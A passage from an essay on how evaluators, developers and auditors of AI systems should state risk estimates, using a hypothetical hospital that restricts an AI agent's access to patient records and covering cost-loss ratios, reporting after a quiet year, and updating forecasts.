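Laboratory experiments support combining a probability with a recommendation, but none tested stating the cost-loss ratio. Each reader can use the ratio to adapt the advice. A small clinic might face the same $40,000 cost but lose only $1 million in a leak, which gives a ratio of 4%. That is in the middle of the evaluator's range of 2% to 6%, so the clinic could reasonably decide either way. At the hospital, even the low end of the range is twice the ratio, so a more precise estimate within the range wouldn't change the decision.

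Nobody has tested the sentence about false alarms. A specific number might work better than the general notice that Bolton and Katok's students received, but it might also make the hospital more likely to ignore the warning. If a trial showed that effect, the evaluator could move the sentence to her follow-up report.

Intelligence analysts already name the signs that would change their judgements, but there is no experiment on how this affects readers. If the evaluator names these signs, the hospital knows what to watch for, and the evaluator will find it harder to explain away contrary evidence later.

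A director may read only the opening, and ODNI requires the main message to come first. The evaluator could begin, "Keep the agent away from patient records this year. We put the chance of a serious leak at 2% to 6%, and the precaution is worthwhile if the chance is above 1%." If the harm had no precedent, she would give the evidence on each side instead of a range and explain why the precaution was worthwhile even on the lower estimates.

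### Reporting after a quiet year

Suppose the hospital followed the advice and nobody stole any records. The evaluator shouldn't claim that the precaution worked unless she can point to an attack that it stopped. She might write, again with invented numbers:

> "You restricted the agent for 12 months and had no leak. We can't tell whether the restriction prevented one. Without it, we would still have expected no leak at 94 to 98 of every 100 hospitals. The agent received 14 requests for other patients' records, more than we had assumed. We now put the chance of a leak next year at 3% to 7% and still advise the restriction."

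This report compares the outcome with the original forecast, gives new evidence and describes how the judgement has changed. ODNI's rule on explaining changes would have helped readers of Anthropic's reports interpret the small changes in its ratings. The evidence for explaining a false alarm comes mainly from the experiments on drivers and may not apply to boards that read one report a year.

One year without a leak at one hospital is almost no evidence against a risk estimate of 2% to 6%. The evaluator can learn more from hospitals that ignored the warning. If 30 of them all went the year without a leak, that result would be about 3.5 times as likely with a 2% risk as with a 6% risk, so she should lower her estimate somewhat. If 100 did, the result would be about 65 times as likely, and she should say plainly that 6% was too high. Even with a 2% risk, all 100 would avoid a leak only about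 13% of the time. These calculations assume that leaks at different hospitals are independent. If the hospitals all use the same agent, one newly discovered flaw could expose them all, so a year without leaks would be less reassuring.

A risk assessor should keep a public list of all her forecasts, including the reassurances. Otherwise people will judge her by the few warnings they remember, and she will be tempted to mention only the ones that came true.

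### What a developer should say and what an auditor should say

Speakers who want to persuade have a reason to prefer words to numbers. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2024) reports two experiments in which people used language strategically when they reported numerical estimates to others. In one, academic researchers described the results of economics papers to government policymakers. In the hospital example, a developer that privately put the chance of a leak at 6% could call it "low" without lying, but would be lying if it said "2%". Regulators and customers should therefore insist most firmly on a number and a defined event when a developer offers reassurance.

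The developer also has information nobody else has, including its incident reports, logs and knowledge of the gaps in its monitoring. It should publish what it can and say what it has left out. It should decide before testing which result would make it delay a release, because it could choose a threshold afterwards to fit any result. If it takes a precaution without proof of danger, it could write, "We have not shown that the model can do this. We are adding safeguards because they cost little and we could not rule it out." A customer would then be less likely to mistake the precaution for a finding.

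An auditor should begin by stating what she examined, what the developer withheld and who paid her. She should then judge the developer's conclusion separately from the argument for it. For example, on the scale adapted from financial audits, METR might have given an adverse opinion on Anthropic's argument about automated research while agreeing with the "very low" rating because of other evidence.

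The auditor should also give her own range rather than just endorse the developer's phrase. She has incentives too. She has reason to exaggerate the risk if she would take the blame for a miss but not for a false alarm, and to play it down if she hopes the developer will hire her again. If she writes for many customers, she should state the cost-loss ratio above which her advice applies, so that each customer can compare it with their own.
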